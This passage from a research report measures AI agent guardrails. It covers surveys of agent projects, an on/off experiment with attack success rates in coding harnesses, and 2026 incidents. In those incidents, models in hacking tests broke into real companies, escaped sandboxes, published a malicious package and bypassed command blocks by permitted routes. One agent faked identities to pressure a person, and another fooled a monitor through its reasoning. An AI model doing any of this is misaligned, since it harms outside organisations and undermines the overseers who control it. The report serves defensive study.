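| Passwords and keys | 155 | 91.6% | 69.0% | 65.8% | 63.9% |
| Plugins and MCP tools | 144 | 93.8% | Not reported | 68.1% | 64.6% |
| Browser sessions | 119 | 92.4% | Not reported | 72.3% | 67.2% |

The category behind the 92.6% figure also covers authorisation, such as a login check on a program's local interface, so the figure does not show that nine in ten of these agents ask a person before running a command. The percentages also barely change from one row to the next, as we would expect if the reviewers had mostly recorded whether a project contained a control anywhere. A project could then count as having approval for commands because it asks before installing a plugin.

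The figure is still far higher than the one in five IBM developers who mentioned human approval, but the products differ and this category is broader.

Tests were less common than controls. Dai and colleagues found conventional software tests in 137 projects (87.3%) and security-oriented tests in 95 (60.5%), but tests for prompt injection or other adversarial input in only eight (5.1%).

A typical security test covers one part of the software. For example, the browser agent browser-use has tests that check whether it blocks prohibited websites and removes password fields from its record of a page. These tests are useful, but they don't show what the agent will do after it reads a hostile page and chooses its own next step. So in most of these projects, a builder could truthfully say "we test our guardrails" without ever having tried to get past one.

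### Controls that cover one route and miss another

The main finding of Dai and colleagues' review is that projects apply controls unevenly, often with a control on one route to an action but no clear equivalent on another. In 123 projects (78.3%), an action checked in the agent's interactive mode might also be reachable through another mode, such as an automatic mode or a programming interface. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, for example, can run shell commands in several ways, and what a command may do depends on the approval and sandbox settings.

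The gaps extended to basic safeguards. About 30% of the projects with command access had no visible sandbox, and 36% of those that handled passwords or keys had no visible way of keeping them out of logs and outputs.

Dai and colleagues recommend defining each control by what it protects, so that the same limit applies whichever interface the agent uses. For example, the folder company from earlier could place its check on the shared folders. A deletion would then trigger the check whether the agent used the delete-file tool, the shell or a script.

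Their warning that a mechanism's presence doesn't show that it works applies to every percentage in the table. The counts could also be too low, because a hosted service may have protections that its public code does not include, or too high, because a sandbox in the code may never run. The reviewers resolved disagreements through discussion but did not calculate how often they initially agreed. The sample excludes closed products and unpopular projects.

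### Written rules with no matching control

Some rules that builders would call guardrails exist only as text for the model. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (Yan, 2026) examined 481 public CLAUDE.md files, in which developers write instructions for Claude Code. It assessed how many of the security rules in these files matched a control that Claude Code already offers, such as a permission rule or a sandbox setting.

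A program extracted sentences containing words such as "must" and "never", and a language model classified 870 of them as security rules. Two security practitioners checked a sample of 180 extracted sentences without seeing the model's answers. Yan estimated that 4.4% of the rules had a matching control under the strictest standard and about 16% did under looser standards.

A match had to cover the whole rule. "Do not run rails credentials" had a match because a permission rule can block that command. Claude Code's built-in controls can't check a change for secrets, so "Never commit secrets or tokens" had no match. A developer could still enforce that rule by adding a separate scanner, so a missing match doesn't mean a rule is unenforceable. A match also doesn't mean that anyone had switched the control on.

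The extraction method found only about two-thirds of the security rules in the files, and GitHub's search ranking influenced which files Yan saw, so the percentage could be quite different elsewhere. But the two rules look alike, and a developer who writes either one gets no message about whether the software will enforce it. Someone who says "our agent never commits secrets" may only be recalling a rule written in the file.

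Rules can also move from an agent's prompt into its software. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examines the source code of eleven coding agents. It reports that Codex's prompt for one model told it not to commit changes (save them to the project's history). The prompt for a later model omits this rule, and a software setting now governs commits. OpenAI sends these prompts from its own servers, so an accurate account of Codex's rules could become outdated without any change to the program on the user's machine.

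### Ten mechanisms in 40 coding harnesses

Zhu and colleagues provide the best evidence on defaults. They selected 40 harnesses, 27 open-source and 13 closed-source, from candidates found in GitHub, vendors' material and security disclosures. The open-source products had to have at least 1,000 stars and recent maintenance. They counted Claude Code as open-source because they used an unofficial copy of its code, recovered from a published software package.

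Three of the researchers studied these products and, with a fourth, grouped what they found into ten mechanisms.

| Mechanism | What it does |
|---|---|
| Auto-approve | Skips some or all requests for confirmation |
| Network isolation | Blocks outgoing connections, or all except approved ones |
| Command allowlist | Lets listed commands run and refuses or queries the rest |
| Command denylist | Blocks listed dangerous commands |
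| MCP permissions | Limits which outside tools the agent can call |
| Prompt-injection filtering | Flags or removes suspicious instructions in text the agent reads |
| Path restriction | Limits which files the agent can read or change |
| Read-only mode | Prevents lasting changes |
| Audit logging | Records actions for later review |
| Project trust | Loads a project's own settings and instructions only if the user trusts the project |

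Two researchers and three language models independently rated each mechanism in each harness, 400 combinations in all. For any rating other than "unknown", the models had to cite specific lines of code or documentation. A rating stood if at least three of the five raters gave it, and the researchers settled the 18 cases without a majority. The two researchers agreed closely, with a score of 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement. The three models scored 0.67. Both scores exclude "unknown" ratings, so they don't show how well the raters agreed on when the evidence was too thin.

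The researchers confirmed that a mechanism was present in 205 combinations and absent in 83, and left the other 112 unresolved. If the confirmed ratings are right, the mechanism is present in between 51% and 79% of the 400 combinations.

Of the 205 mechanisms present, 109 are off until the user enables them. The other 96 are active by default, and users can switch off 64 of those with a single setting. The 109 include auto-approve in 26 of the 30 harnesses that offer it, but auto-approve is a risk setting, so leaving it off is the safe choice. Excluding auto-approve, 92 of the remaining 175 mechanisms (53%) are active by default and 83 (47%) are opt-in.

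Read-only mode also affects the total. It is opt-in in 30 of the 31 harnesses that have it, because a coding agent usually needs to edit files. If we leave it out as well, 91 of the remaining 144 mechanisms (63%) are active by default, but 20 of those 91 are logs, which don't block anything.

A buyer would therefore learn little from an overall percentage and should ask about each mechanism. MCP permissions, for example, were active by default in 22 of the 29 harnesses known to have them. The researchers confirmed prompt-injection filtering in only four harnesses, found it absent in 13 and could not tell for the other 23, which included every closed-source product.

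Overall, 53.1% of the ratings for closed-source products were "unknown", compared with 15.9% for open-source ones. This difference reflects how much outsiders can verify, so closed products may have as many guardrails as open ones, or more.

Defaults can also change quickly. Zhu and colleagues, who collected their material up to 31 August 2026, rated auto-approve as opt-in for Claude Code. But Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) says the company began making "auto mode" the default for new sessions on several subscription plans on 14 August. In this mode, a model-based check replaces most approval prompts. It would arguably count as auto-approve under the researchers' definition, which includes any mode that skips some confirmations, although it is much safer than no check.

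### How the on/off experiment worked

To find out what these mechanisms do in practice, Zhu and colleagues tested nine of them in six harnesses: Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI, gptme, Qwen Code and GitHub Copilot. They left out audit logging because it doesn't affect what happens during a task. Each harness had at most one mechanism rated absent or unknown, so these six are better equipped than most of the 40.

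The researchers prepared 23 coding tasks, such as repairing a job scheduler. Each combined a legitimate user request with material meant to lead the agent into an unauthorised action. That action was never needed to complete the request.

For each comparison, the researchers switched one mechanism on or off and kept the task, the attack and the other settings the same. They ran each combination ten times, each time in a fresh copy of the environment, for a total of 2,500 trials. The same model, GLM-5.2, controlled the agent in every trial.

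After each trial, scripts that the agent could not access checked whether the user's requirements were met and whether the attack had succeeded, for instance by changing a protected file or sending secret data planted for the experiment to a test server. This is more reliable than reading the agent's replies, because an agent can say it won't do something and still do it.

Attack success is the share of attack checks that found the attack's intended effect. Task completion is the share of the user's requirements that the agent met, so a half-finished task earns partial credit. Many trials involved several checks of each kind, so 60 checks are weaker evidence than 60 separate trials would be.

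### What each mechanism did

| Mechanism | Harnesses compared | Attack success, off → on | Task completion, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-approve (a risk setting) | 6 | 29.2% → 95.6% | 77.1% → 95.4% |
| Network isolation | 6 | 57.1% → 0.8% | 90.9% → 66.4% |
| Command allowlist | 6 | 98.1% → 50.0% | 99.2% → 97.7% |
| Command denylist | 4 | 41.7% → 1.3% | 94.6% → 99.8% |
| MCP permissions | 6 | 82.2% → 54.2% | 73.3% → 73.9% |
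| Prompt-injection filtering | 1 | 26.7% → 23.3% | 85.0% → 83.1% |
| Path restriction | 4 | 95.0% → 46.9% | 81.6% → 81.9% |
| Read-only mode | 6 | 8.3% → 0.8% | 69.8% → 35.8% |
| Project trust | 5 | 75.3% → 40.3% | 100% → 80.0% |

Each mechanism was tested on its own tasks and attacks, so the table can't be used to rank them. Read-only mode, for example, reduced attack success by only 7.5 points, but it couldn't have reduced it much more because few of the attacks in its tasks worked without it.

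Network isolation stopped nearly all the attacks it faced but reduced task completion by 24.5 points. Almost all of that loss came from requirements that depended on a network connection, such as downloading a package. Agents did equally well on checks of local code with and without isolation. The loss from read-only mode likewise came almost entirely from requirements to change something. These guardrails might not reduce completion of tasks that require neither network access nor changes, so a builder could reasonably use them for some jobs and not for others.

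Several other mechanisms reduced task completion little or not at all. The command denylist improved it, partly because some of the blocked actions would have put secret material into reports the user had asked for. Project trust lowered completion only in Gemini CLI, which refused to start in projects the user had not marked as trusted, so it completed no tasks and no attacks on it succeeded. In the other four harnesses, task completion stayed at 100% while attack success fell from 75.8% to 50.4%.

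The result for MCP permissions averages two very different outcomes. On two of its three tasks, limiting the available tools reduced attack success from 83% to 8% across the six harnesses. On the third, attack success fell only from 82% to 77%, because some of the tools still permitted could change protected records.

Only gptme could be compared with its prompt-injection filter on and off. Attacks succeeded in 16 of 60 checks without the filter and 14 with it, too small a difference to show that the filter helped. The filter looks for recognisable patterns and adds a warning, so it may miss an instruction that resembles an ordinary part of the work. This one comparison can't show whether better filters would do more. Attack success was 30% in Gemini CLI, which always filters, and 13% in GitHub Copilot, which has no filter, but the two products differ in many other ways, so these figures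 don't show whether filtering helps either.

### The same guardrail in different products

Path restriction is the clearest example of a guardrail that can be switched on without working. Turning it on reduced attack success from 100% to zero in Codex CLI and from 90% to zero in gptme. But attack success in Claude Code was 97.5% with or without it, and in Qwen Code it reduced attack success by only 2.5 points. Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot always restrict paths, yet attacks succeeded in at least 90% of checks.

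Zhu and colleagues don't explain each of these results, but differences in coverage seem a likely cause. Claude Code's sandbox, for example, does not cover its built-in file tools. Builders of all six products could truthfully report that their harness restricts which files the agent can reach, but that statement would have been useful to customers concerned about these attacks for only two of the products and misleading for the other four.

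With command allowlists on, attack success also varied, from 18% in Qwen Code to 95% in gptme. In one Qwen Code trial, the harness blocked an unauthorised program, and the agent then ran it by another route that the list permitted. The user's task did not require the program, and the agent completed the same task without it in a separate trial.

A guardrail that users can't switch off may still leave gaps. Codex CLI and gptme both have command denylists that are always on, yet attacks on those tasks succeeded 10% of the time in Codex CLI and 40% in gptme. In the four harnesses where the researchers could switch a denylist on, the rate was between 0% and 5%.

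User reports show that agents also get past their limits in ordinary use, without an attacker. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) examined 16,586 problems that users had reported to the developers of coding tools and confirmed 547 safety failures. In 100 of these, the agent got around an access control, a deny list or a permission limit. Nobody recorded how often the same controls worked, so we can't calculate a failure rate from these reports.

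### How much depends on the model

The attack success rates in the experiment are not estimates for current products with their usual models. A different model might ignore more of the attacks, which would lower the rates with or without a guardrail on.

Another test shows how large this effect could be. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each against Claude Code and Codex. An average of 0.09% of attacks succeeded against the latest Claude models of July 2026 with all permission checks bypassed, and none succeeded in auto mode. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 19% succeeded in Codex's least restricted mode and 5.8% succeeded with Codex's automatic review on.

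The two experiments used different attacks, and Anthropic paid for a test of its own product, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. But a success rate of 0.09% without safeguards is so far below the 95.6% that Zhu and colleagues measured under auto-approve that the choice of model and attack must matter a great deal. A guardrail also has far fewer attacks left to stop when they rarely succeed against the model alone. Comparing results with a guardrail on and off is probably a better guide to whether it can work than to how many attacks it would stop in a particular company's agent.

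Zhu and colleagues also ran the tasks in containers with simulated services and had a model, Qwen3.8-27B, answer the approval requests in place of a person. With auto-approve off and that model reviewing each request, 29.2% of attacks succeeded. The rate might be lower, or considerably higher, if people reviewed the requests.

### Why people switch guardrails off

A guardrail inconveniences builders and users whenever it slows or blocks a task, but it helps only when something would otherwise have gone wrong. A company that ships its agent with network isolation on may get complaints about failed downloads within a day, whereas with isolation off it may not see an attack for months. This makes it tempting to leave the protection off even if the expected harm is greater than the inconvenience.

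Turning on auto-approve, which skips requests for approval, raised task completion by between 31 and 45 points in GitHub Copilot, gptme and Qwen Code. It changed task completion by less than three points in Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, so asking for approval does not always hinder the work. In Gemini CLI, auto-approve added 2.3 points of task completion but raised attack success from 3% to 100%, which looks like a very bad trade-off.

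But these figures leave out much of what makes approval prompts annoying, because a model answered every request. A person has to stop other work to read each one, and gets tired. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those cases, the user had let actions through automatically, often because the alternative was hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt had not made the consequences clear. For example, a request to run "setup.py" looks routine but doesn't show what the script contains.

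Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule letting some shell commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. The high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, since most requests are probably harmless. Users also rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them, which suggests that they read when they have a real decision to make.

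To test people's attention more directly, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers and replace one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects and may have cared less than real users would, but the decline is hard to explain without some kind of fatigue.

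People may be more careful with actions they recognise as sensitive. In Wu and colleagues' survey of coding-agent users, 21% did not closely review requests to read secrets or other sensitive files before approving them, compared with 36% for requests to use the internet or connected tools. Those who checked the agent's changes line by line were also less likely to approve destructive commands without close review.

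The alternatives to approval prompts also have drawbacks. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the company's sandbox as safe but demanding to maintain, because users have to configure each new capability. Auto mode takes less effort. In the experiment with paid testers, its model-based check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, far more than people did. However, an earlier version missed 17% of a set of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic acknowledges that auto mode could be worse than approval prompts for someone who reviews every action carefully.

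Auto mode also checks only some actions, in this case on purpose. It checks shell commands, web requests and outside tools, but not edits to files inside the project. Anthropic reasons that users can review those edits later through version control, and skipping the check saves time. This compromise is sensible for most code, but not for a project folder with files the user has never saved to version control. A builder who told customers that "a second model reviews every action" would be wrong, because the check skips project file edits, the actions coding agents perform most often.

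These habits make it harder to judge whether a builder's report is true. A company may ship an agent that asks before each command and describe it accurately, yet a quarter of sessions may still start with those prompts turned off. Anthropic can see this in its usage data. A company whose customers run the agent on their own machines may not know how many have turned the prompts off.

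## What have incidents shown about guardrails that builders believed were in place?

In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google each learned that hacking tests meant to run offline had been connected to the internet, and that their models had broken into real organisations. The first known break-in happened in January, after the failure of a command that should have let the model stop. Nobody noticed the open connection until late July. Other incidents that year involved a boundary that was mainly an instruction, and an environment that its builders wrongly believed was sealed. These cases show how builders can be mistaken about a guardrail, but they don't establish how often this happens.

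### Tests that were supposed to be offline

Before releasing a new model, AI companies test how well it can hack. In a common exercise called capture the flag, the model has to break into a fictional target and find hidden text. The companies often switch off some of the model's safeguards to measure its full ability, which leaves the isolation of the test environment as the main protection for everyone else.

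Irregular, a security company, built or ran such tests for all four companies. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the prompts told Claude that it was in a simulation and had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test machines online, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew.

In some tests, the fictional target also had the same name as a real company or website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked one such company in four runs, downloading user data and deleting records. OpenAI (2026) reported that one of its models had exploited a real website after a similar coincidence. Meta said its model had exploited a weakness in another company's service (ABC News, *Meta says its AI model hacked another company*, 2026). Sabin (2026) reported in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Google's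 Gemini broke into three companies in May. It guessed passwords at one and used login details from a public repository at the other two.

The attacks were mostly basic, and the models reached the internet without having to break through any barrier. Irregular stressed that this was not a "sandbox escape", according to Semafor.

Each side seems to have relied on the other. Anthropic blames a "misunderstanding" between the two companies, and Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes the internet access as "unintentionally made available". An unnamed source told Sabin that Irregular and the AI companies had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. Irregular normally checks that a fictional target's name doesn't belong to a real company, and it blamed "human oversight" for the failure to do so, according to CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox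 escape incidents*. An employee of any of these companies could have said in good faith that the tests were isolated, much as the independent developers in the interviews trusted their suppliers to be secure.

Anthropic discovered the incidents partly by luck. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment in a separate incident, which prompted Anthropic to review its own records. Anthropic began the review on 23 July, stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day and had identified three incidents by 24 July. Two of the three affected organisations had not noticed anything, and Anthropic had not yet managed to reach the third. In August, while collecting records for an outside investigation by METR, Anthropic found the January incident, which its first search had missed.

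Anthropic acknowledges that checking every path to the internet before the tests began could have prevented the incidents. That check is much easier than judging whether a model-based filter works, because someone only has to try to connect from each machine. Although network isolation stopped nearly every attack it faced in the controlled experiment on coding harnesses, it gives no protection when it is off.

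Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense". Anthropic paused outside tests of unreleased models and built a classifier that blocks attempts to escape a test environment and alerts a person. It also asked its testing partners to verify isolation before every evaluation and to monitor runs live. Semafor reported that Irregular has since cut off all internet access for the models it tests, although Irregular had argued in its account of the incidents that realistic tests sometimes need controlled access.

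Anthropic also now advises testers to write "You should not access the internet" in prompts instead of "You do not have internet access". The second sentence describes a guardrail that was not in place in these tests. It may have made matters worse, because a model told it is offline has a reason to treat a real website as fake.

### The missing barrier and the models' conduct

The open connection let the models reach real companies, but it does not explain why they attacked them. In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model does not act as its developers intend. It revised this view in September after a longer investigation. It still believed proper isolation would have prevented the incidents, but it also found that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing, and had been willing to risk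 harm to finish a task.

Some of the evidence comes from replays. The researchers restarted a model from a chosen point in the record, sometimes after editing what it had read, and observed what it did next.

| Model | How its written reasoning described the targets | How the run ended | What replays found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company that was part of the exercise | The company's service stopped responding | A notice that access was not permitted cut contact with the company from 69% of replays to 23% |
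| Claude Mythos 5 | Simulated | The session timed out | Stronger hints that the internet was real made little difference, but a plain statement ended the original plan |
| Internal research model | Simulated, and later real | The model stopped its attack | It stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | Part of the exercise | The model used up its budget | Not studied in the same depth |

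Anthropic was most concerned about Mythos 5, which published a malicious software package in a public library that programmers around the world use. Separate copies of the model later reviewed each piece of evidence from that run in isolation and classified 79% of it as coming from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly identified evidence as real in its written reasoning in only three cases, or about 1% of its actions.

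A guardrail that exists only as text can weaken as an agent works, unlike a closed network connection. In the replays, a reminder to leave everything outside the task alone stopped Mythos 5 90% of the time when it was the last thing the model had read, and 40% of the time when the model had taken three more turns since the reminder.

Google's model stopped as soon as it recognised that the companies were real, according to Sabin, but this is weak evidence of a reliable safeguard. Anthropic's internal research model also stopped by itself, and in July the company found that somewhat encouraging. The replays suggest that it may have stopped by luck, although it might eventually have stopped in them too if the researchers had let each one run longer.

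Anthropic admits that its July account relied too much on what Claude had said it believed. The model's explanation was useful evidence, as a builder's account of their software is, but the researchers needed to compare it with what the model did. A company's first report of an incident can therefore be wrong about the cause, even when the company is trying to be open.

In July, Anthropic also said that the safeguards on its publicly available models would have blocked these attacks. It later tested this on the records of the first three incidents and found that its classifiers for hacking requests would have stopped all three. But Claude Code's auto mode, which uses a different check, would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions, 55% of Opus 4.7's and only 7% of the internal research model's. The check had instructions not to block ordinary capture-the-flag activity, which may explain the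 7% figure.

A separate monitor that reviews records after the fact flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. When the researchers removed the model's written reasoning from the records but kept its actions, the monitor flagged about 50%. The reasoning had evidently led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. A builder who says "a second model reviews what the agent does" should therefore be able to specify what that second model is shown.

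### A stop command that did not work

In the January incident, the early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable, so it could no longer finish the task. It recognised this and tried to end the session, but the command failed because Anthropic's harness was misconfigured. The model tried to give up seven more times. Eventually it found a way onto the internet, broke into a system belonging to an unrelated third party and read one person's personal information.

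Giving an agent a way to stop when it is stuck can be an important guardrail, though it is easy to overlook. Anthropic replayed the internal research model's run with an added instruction that offered a command for ending an impossible task without penalty. Every time, the model gave up within four turns of discovering that its target had gone offline. The January break-in involved a different model, so this result doesn't prove that a working command would have prevented the break-in, but it makes that seem likely.

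Anthropic now asks testers to confirm that each challenge can be solved, because agents given an impossible task tend to look for other ways to complete it. The harness had a stop command that failed when run. Someone who only read the harness might have concluded that the agent could stop, so an auditor would have to run the command to discover the problem.

### A boundary that was mostly an instruction

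The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, had a different problem in July 2026. It had deliberately given agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. The prompt named the simulated networks the agents were allowed to attack and several systems they were not, but it did not explain how they were allowed to use the rest of the internet. AISI considers this omission a possible cause of what happened next.

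AISI identified 19 events in which agents went beyond the test. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which, among other things, registered accounts with outside services and reused an access token that another company's agent had left in public. In another case, according to ABC News, an agent created fake online identities to pressure a person into approving malicious code.

AISI knew that the connection was open, so it had not misreported its isolation. It had relied on the agents to respect a boundary that the software did not enforce, and had described that boundary incompletely. The boundary resembled the security rules in CLAUDE.md files that have no matching control, but the consequences were far more serious.

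AISI also found its problem much faster. Its evaluation started on 25 July, and its security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July. AISI contained the activity within about an hour. Anthropic had monitored some risky tests live, but it generally reviewed only a sample of records afterwards. Neither organisation's boundary held, but AISI's monitoring worked as a second guardrail.

### Sandboxes that leaked

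The incident that prompted Anthropic's review shows that isolation can fail even when it is switched on. EDRM's *Recent AI Evaluation Incidents Expose Gaps in Containment, Configuration, and Evidence* (2026) explains that OpenAI's test environment gave its models no direct internet access but let them reach a program that supplies software packages. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that program and used it to reach a machine with internet access. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and took the test answers from its database. Hugging Face's security team detected the intrusion independently.

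A statement that the models had "no direct internet access" would have been accurate here. OpenAI could hardly have listed a flaw that nobody knew about, but an auditor could have listed the package program as a route to the internet and asked what would happen if it failed. Somebody could have found the fault in the Irregular tests by trying to open a website, while finding OpenAI's would have taken a skilled attacker or a capable model acting as one. Anthropic now asks its partners to have the model under test try to escape the sandbox, under close supervision, before an evaluation begins.

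The package that Mythos 5 published also exposed a weakness in a commercial product. The library removed the package within an hour, but fifteen outside systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes that they all belonged to security companies, which install new packages in sandboxes to check them for malicious code. One company's scanner leaked its own login details during this check, and Mythos 5 used them to get into the company's live database.

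That company could truthfully have told its customers that it opened suspicious packages in a sandbox. The sandbox did not protect the database, because the code inside it could obtain the means to log in from elsewhere. This account comes from Anthropic, which has not named the company, so outsiders can't compare it with the company's own description of its system.

### What incidents can show, and what they can't

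One well-documented incident is enough to show that a type of gap occurs. Several leading AI companies ran hacking tests on an open connection without noticing, which a builder might have thought far-fetched before July 2026. The records also show how it happened, including the reliance on a supplier, the untested assumption and the prompt that repeated it. An auditor can check for each of these.

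Incidents, like the prosecutions of defence contractors, can't show how common such gaps are, because the public hears only about the ones that somebody discovers and reports. Most of the organisations that Claude attacked might never have known if Anthropic hadn't told them. Irregular says it notified the relevant AI companies in late July, but Google didn't publicly confirm its incidents until 18 September, and The Wall Street Journal reported them first.

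Gaps that cause no outside harm are even easier to miss, because a list of break-ins would not include them. When Anthropic reviewed its recent tests, it found "various sandboxing misconfigurations" that models had made use of, none of which had compromised an outside system. It had also discovered earlier that some training runs had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning. Anthropic tries hard to avoid this because it could teach a model to hide that reasoning.

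Months without an incident are poor evidence that a guardrail is on, because even an open connection rarely led to a break-in. Anthropic's July review covered 141,006 runs in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, and six of them, or about one in 23,500, involved unauthorised access to a real organisation. If every run had carried that risk independently, a team doing 1,000 runs would have had about a 96% chance of seeing no break-in. Most teams would have been even more likely to see none, because the risk was concentrated in a few challenges, and one challenge accounted for four of the six runs.

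The one-in-23,500 figure measures how often models in hacking tests, with some of their safeguards off, did serious harm when they may have had an open connection. It isn't a failure rate for guardrails either. An ordinary office agent has much less reason to attack anyone, but it might run for years with the same fault.

Four companies reported break-ins during Irregular's tests, but Irregular says the same problems in its environment led to them. In an estimate of how often builders are wrong about isolation, the break-ins are therefore closer to one independent failure than to four.

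Companies that search more thoroughly also find more problems. After the January incident became known, Anthropic searched about 481 million records, reviewed the 9.2 million that its first scan had flagged, and found no further cases as serious. A company without such records could not have done this search, so its lack of known incidents would be little evidence that its guardrails worked.

As with the contractors' scores, estimating how often builders are wrong would require a random sample. Researchers would need to draw it from guardrails that builders say are on and record when they checked each one, because a setting can change the next day. Only continuous proof that a guardrail is running would cover the time between checks.

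## How large is the gap likely to be for agent guardrails?

Nobody has drawn such a sample, so any figure for agent guardrails must rely on related evidence. The share of reported guardrails that are present, switched on, complete and effective is 70% in one scenario and 7% in another. That range is too wide to serve as an estimate, but the scenarios show that the share depends mostly on whether guardrails cover every route to an action. Auditing a few dozen randomly chosen builders would narrow the range more than another large survey would.

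### The share we want to know

Suppose many builders report the same guardrail, such as approval before deletion. We want to know what share of them have a guardrail that meets the other four conditions. The gap is the remaining share. We can write the share we want as a product of conditional probabilities, where the vertical bar means "given":

P(all four | reported) = P(present | reported) × P(on | reported, present) × P(complete | reported, present, on) × P(effective | reported, present, on, complete)

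Each factor is a share of only the builders who met the earlier conditions. Suppose 100 builders report the guardrail and 90 of them have it in their code. Of those 90, 80 have it switched on. Of those 80, 40 apply it to every route, and for 36 of those 40 it stops the action in a test. The product is 90/100 × 80/90 × 40/80 × 36/40 = 36/100, so the gap is 64%.

Two of the conditions, effectiveness and completeness, need a standard. Few guardrails stop every attack, so in the scenarios a guardrail is effective if no more than 5% of attack checks succeed against it. Completeness depends on what the builder claimed, so a prompt that is complete for a narrow claim can be incomplete for a broader one.

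### A small-gap and a large-gap scenario

Each of the eight inputs below is either borrowed, meaning it comes from a different group or a related question, or assumed, meaning it is a guess. None was measured in agents whose builders had reported the guardrail in question, because no study has compared builders' reports with the agents they built.

| Condition | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
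| Present, if reported | 97% (assumed) | 83% (borrowed from Android privacy policies) |
| Switched on, if present | 95% (assumed) | 75% (borrowed from Claude Code sessions) |
| Complete, if switched on | 80% (assumed) | 22% (borrowed from open-source agent projects) |
| Effective, if complete | 95% (assumed) | 50% (borrowed from tests of coding harnesses) |
| **All four** | **70%** | **7%** |

The borrowed figures are all weak evidence for the size of this gap. Of the Android apps whose policies denied some use of data, 17% contradicted a denial and the other 83% did not. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed, but that is a share of sessions, not of builders. The 22% comes from Dai and colleagues, who found that the other 78% of projects might let an agent reach a checked action through another mode, but did not confirm that an agent could actually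 do so in any of them.

The 50% comes from Zhu and colleagues' on/off experiment. They made 38 comparisons, each of one mechanism in one harness, excluding auto-approve because it is a risk setting. In 19 of the 38, at most 5% of attack checks succeeded with the mechanism on.

Completeness has the largest effect. Lowering only that input from 80% to 22% in the small-gap scenario reduces the result from 70% to 19%. Changing any other single input to its large-gap value leaves the result at 37% or higher. The first two conditions alone give 92% in the small-gap scenario and 62% in the large-gap scenario, so even on pessimistic assumptions most builders are right that their guardrail exists and is on.

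*guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) gives some direct support for a low completeness figure. It lists 15 paths by which an agent's actions can take effect, from ordinary tool calls to background programs that keep running after the call has ended. By its analysis, a harness's own permission checks reliably reach five of the 15, and another five escape every control outside the kernel, the core of the operating system. A control in the kernel could in principle check 13 paths, but the one such product in the paper's tests checked only seven of 15 actions. Most of this analysis is untested, because the trials covered only four paths.

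By a strict standard, hardly any harness checks everything an agent can do. But a builder's claim may cover only a few of these paths, and an agent without a shell has fewer of them. The large-gap scenario is probably closer to the truth for a claim as broad as "asks before deleting anything", while the small-gap scenario seems closer for a claim about one named function.

### Why the published rates can't simply be multiplied

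The product is exact only if each rate is measured among builders who met all the earlier conditions, and the published rates weren't. For example, of the mechanisms that Zhu and colleagues confirmed, 47% were active by default. The share in use is probably higher for mechanisms that builders bring up in an interview, since many builders will remember a mechanism because they turned it on. Similarly, the 92.6% of command-running projects with some approval or authorisation control include projects whose developers never claimed to have one.

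Multiplying rates from separate studies can also understate how often teams meet every condition, because careful teams tend to be careful about everything. Suppose half of all teams meet each condition 95% of the time and the other half meet each one 45% of the time. The average rate for each condition is 70%, and multiplying four of those averages gives 24%. But the careful teams meet all four conditions 81% of the time and the others 4% of the time, so the actual overall rate is 43%.

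The large-gap scenario also counts some failures twice. When Qwen Code blocked an unauthorised program and the agent then ran it by a permitted route, the experiment recorded a successful attack, which made the guardrail look ineffective. The underlying fault was that the guardrail didn't cover every route, and the scenario had already counted that as incompleteness. If guardrails that cover every route are 95% effective, as in the small-gap scenario, the large-gap result rises from 7% to 13%.

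### Are agents worse than ordinary software?

Builders' reports about agents are likely to be less accurate than reports about ordinary software, partly because many guardrails are themselves models. A builder who has watched such a guardrail work for a month knows only how it handled that month's inputs. Builders also depend on other teams' components and on outside tools, which they may know only by description.

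Agents also change quickly. Lee and colleagues interviewed 35 IBM developers, and nine said time pressure had led them to put off safeguards, especially when products or models changed faster than their teams could evaluate new protections. A new model may write a command in a form that an old permission rule doesn't match, so a true report can become false without anyone editing the guardrail. Switching models can also help, because newer models resist many attacks that worked on older ones.

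There are also reasons to expect a smaller gap. Many agents have public code, so any user who reads it could discover that a guardrail the builder reported doesn't exist. The builders in the interviews were often frank about weak controls. Large companies have security staff who review agents before release. Such reviews are only moderate evidence of a smaller gap, because *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) reports that proprietary agents had weaknesses similar to those of open-source ones despite stricter review.

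Agent builders may well be as accurate as other developers about whether a guardrail exists, because public code and company reviews make it hard to stay wrong about that. They may well be less accurate about whether the guardrail covers every route and works, because outside tools, changing models and model-based checks make this hard to know.

### How much do people shade their answers?

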